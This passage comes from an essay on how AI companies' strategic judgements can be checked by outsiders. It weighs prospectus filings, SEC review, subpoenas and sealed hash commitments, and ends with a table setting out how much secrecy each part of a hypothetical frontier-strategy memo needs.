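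Zinner found no separate announcement of this decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public therefore learned of an important judgement about the company's own research from an investor document, and could see how the wording had changed within about two weeks.

But outsiders can't check the judgement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that redactions had kept out of its November assessment. A sealed commitment would suit this case well. Anthropic could have published a hash of its forecasts on 10 November, with a reveal date in 2028. Rivals would have learned nothing from the hash, and readers could eventually have compared the forecasts with what happened.

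The filing also opened some of Anthropic's broader strategy to criticism. After a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also thought the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His reading bears directly on the memo's fifth claim, that the company will give up revenue or its lead when safety calls for it. Critics can now compare what Anthropic tells investors about its plans with what it tells the public about its principles.

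Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so executives have good reason to get the facts right. But lawyers list every conceivable risk to protect the company, which makes it hard to tell a serious worry from a routine one. The SEC doesn't vouch for the reasoning either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

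The SEC usually publishes its staff's questions and the company's replies some weeks after a review ends, so part of the confidential exchange becomes public. But its staff ask about what matters to investors, and whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices has little effect on the share price. A company that doesn't sell shares to the public also doesn't have to publish a prospectus.

### Subpoenas

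A subpoena is the only method here that lets people outside the company choose which documents to demand. Courts, legislative committees and many government agencies can order a company to hand over records relevant to a case or an inquiry, including the drafts and emails it would least like to show. The founders' emails that came out during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how informative such records can be.

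Outside critics can't issue subpoenas. The first people to read subpoenaed documents have a duty to win a case or finish an investigation, and they may never ask whether the strategy was wise. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets under seal, and agencies have their own confidentiality rules, though a legislative committee may have more freedom to publish.

Companies can also prepare for subpoenas by writing less down. In 2024 the judge in the US government's case against Google over internet search wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had kept many internal chats for only 24 hours unless employees changed the setting, and staff had copied lawyers into messages hoping to keep them privileged. If AI companies respond to frequent subpoenas in the same way, even their own staff could have fewer written arguments about strategy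 to check. Subpoenas are therefore better suited to investigating suspected wrongdoing than to routine review.

### The least secrecy each part needs

Material in the frontier memo needs several of these arrangements. The table adds the weakest terms for a joint slowdown, which such a memo might also record.

| Part of the memo | Least secrecy that protects it | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|---|
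| The argument for staying at the frontier | None | Anyone, now |
| The conditions for giving up the lead | None, apart from negotiating terms | Anyone, now |
| The paragraph on the training method | Redact it and label the gap; release it once others have published the method | A confidential reviewer now, experts later |
| Estimates of how far behind each rival is | Publish the method and a range; seal the exact figures with a hash for a year or two | Anyone can check the method now and the figures later |
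| The unflattering account of another chief executive | Cut the insults; keep the evidence that the company is more careful than its rival | Anyone, now |
| The list of senators to approach | Hold it back until after the vote | Anyone, after the vote |
| The weakest terms for a joint slowdown | Seal them until talks end; an enclave could test for overlap | Negotiators now, anyone later |
| Ten pages of shorthand | None, once the sensitive details are out | Patient readers now |

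Of everything in the memo, the company is most likely to wrongly redact the account of the other chief executive, because it looks like gossip. The memo's first claim is that the company is more careful than whichever rival would lead in its place, and critics need to know if the evidence for that is one executive's low opinion of another. The company can remove the adjectives and keep the incidents behind the opinion.

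The shorthand is a matter of effort more than secrecy. In the discussion under his challenge, Rob Bensinger argued that on very uncertain subjects, readers gain more from seeing how people reason than from their polished conclusions. A commenter replied that the vague hunches and overlooked pitfalls in rough notes mislead people, and that explaining one's thinking clearly takes polish. Both are probably right about some readers. The company could post the ten pages as they are, with a one-page summary and a note that they are unedited.
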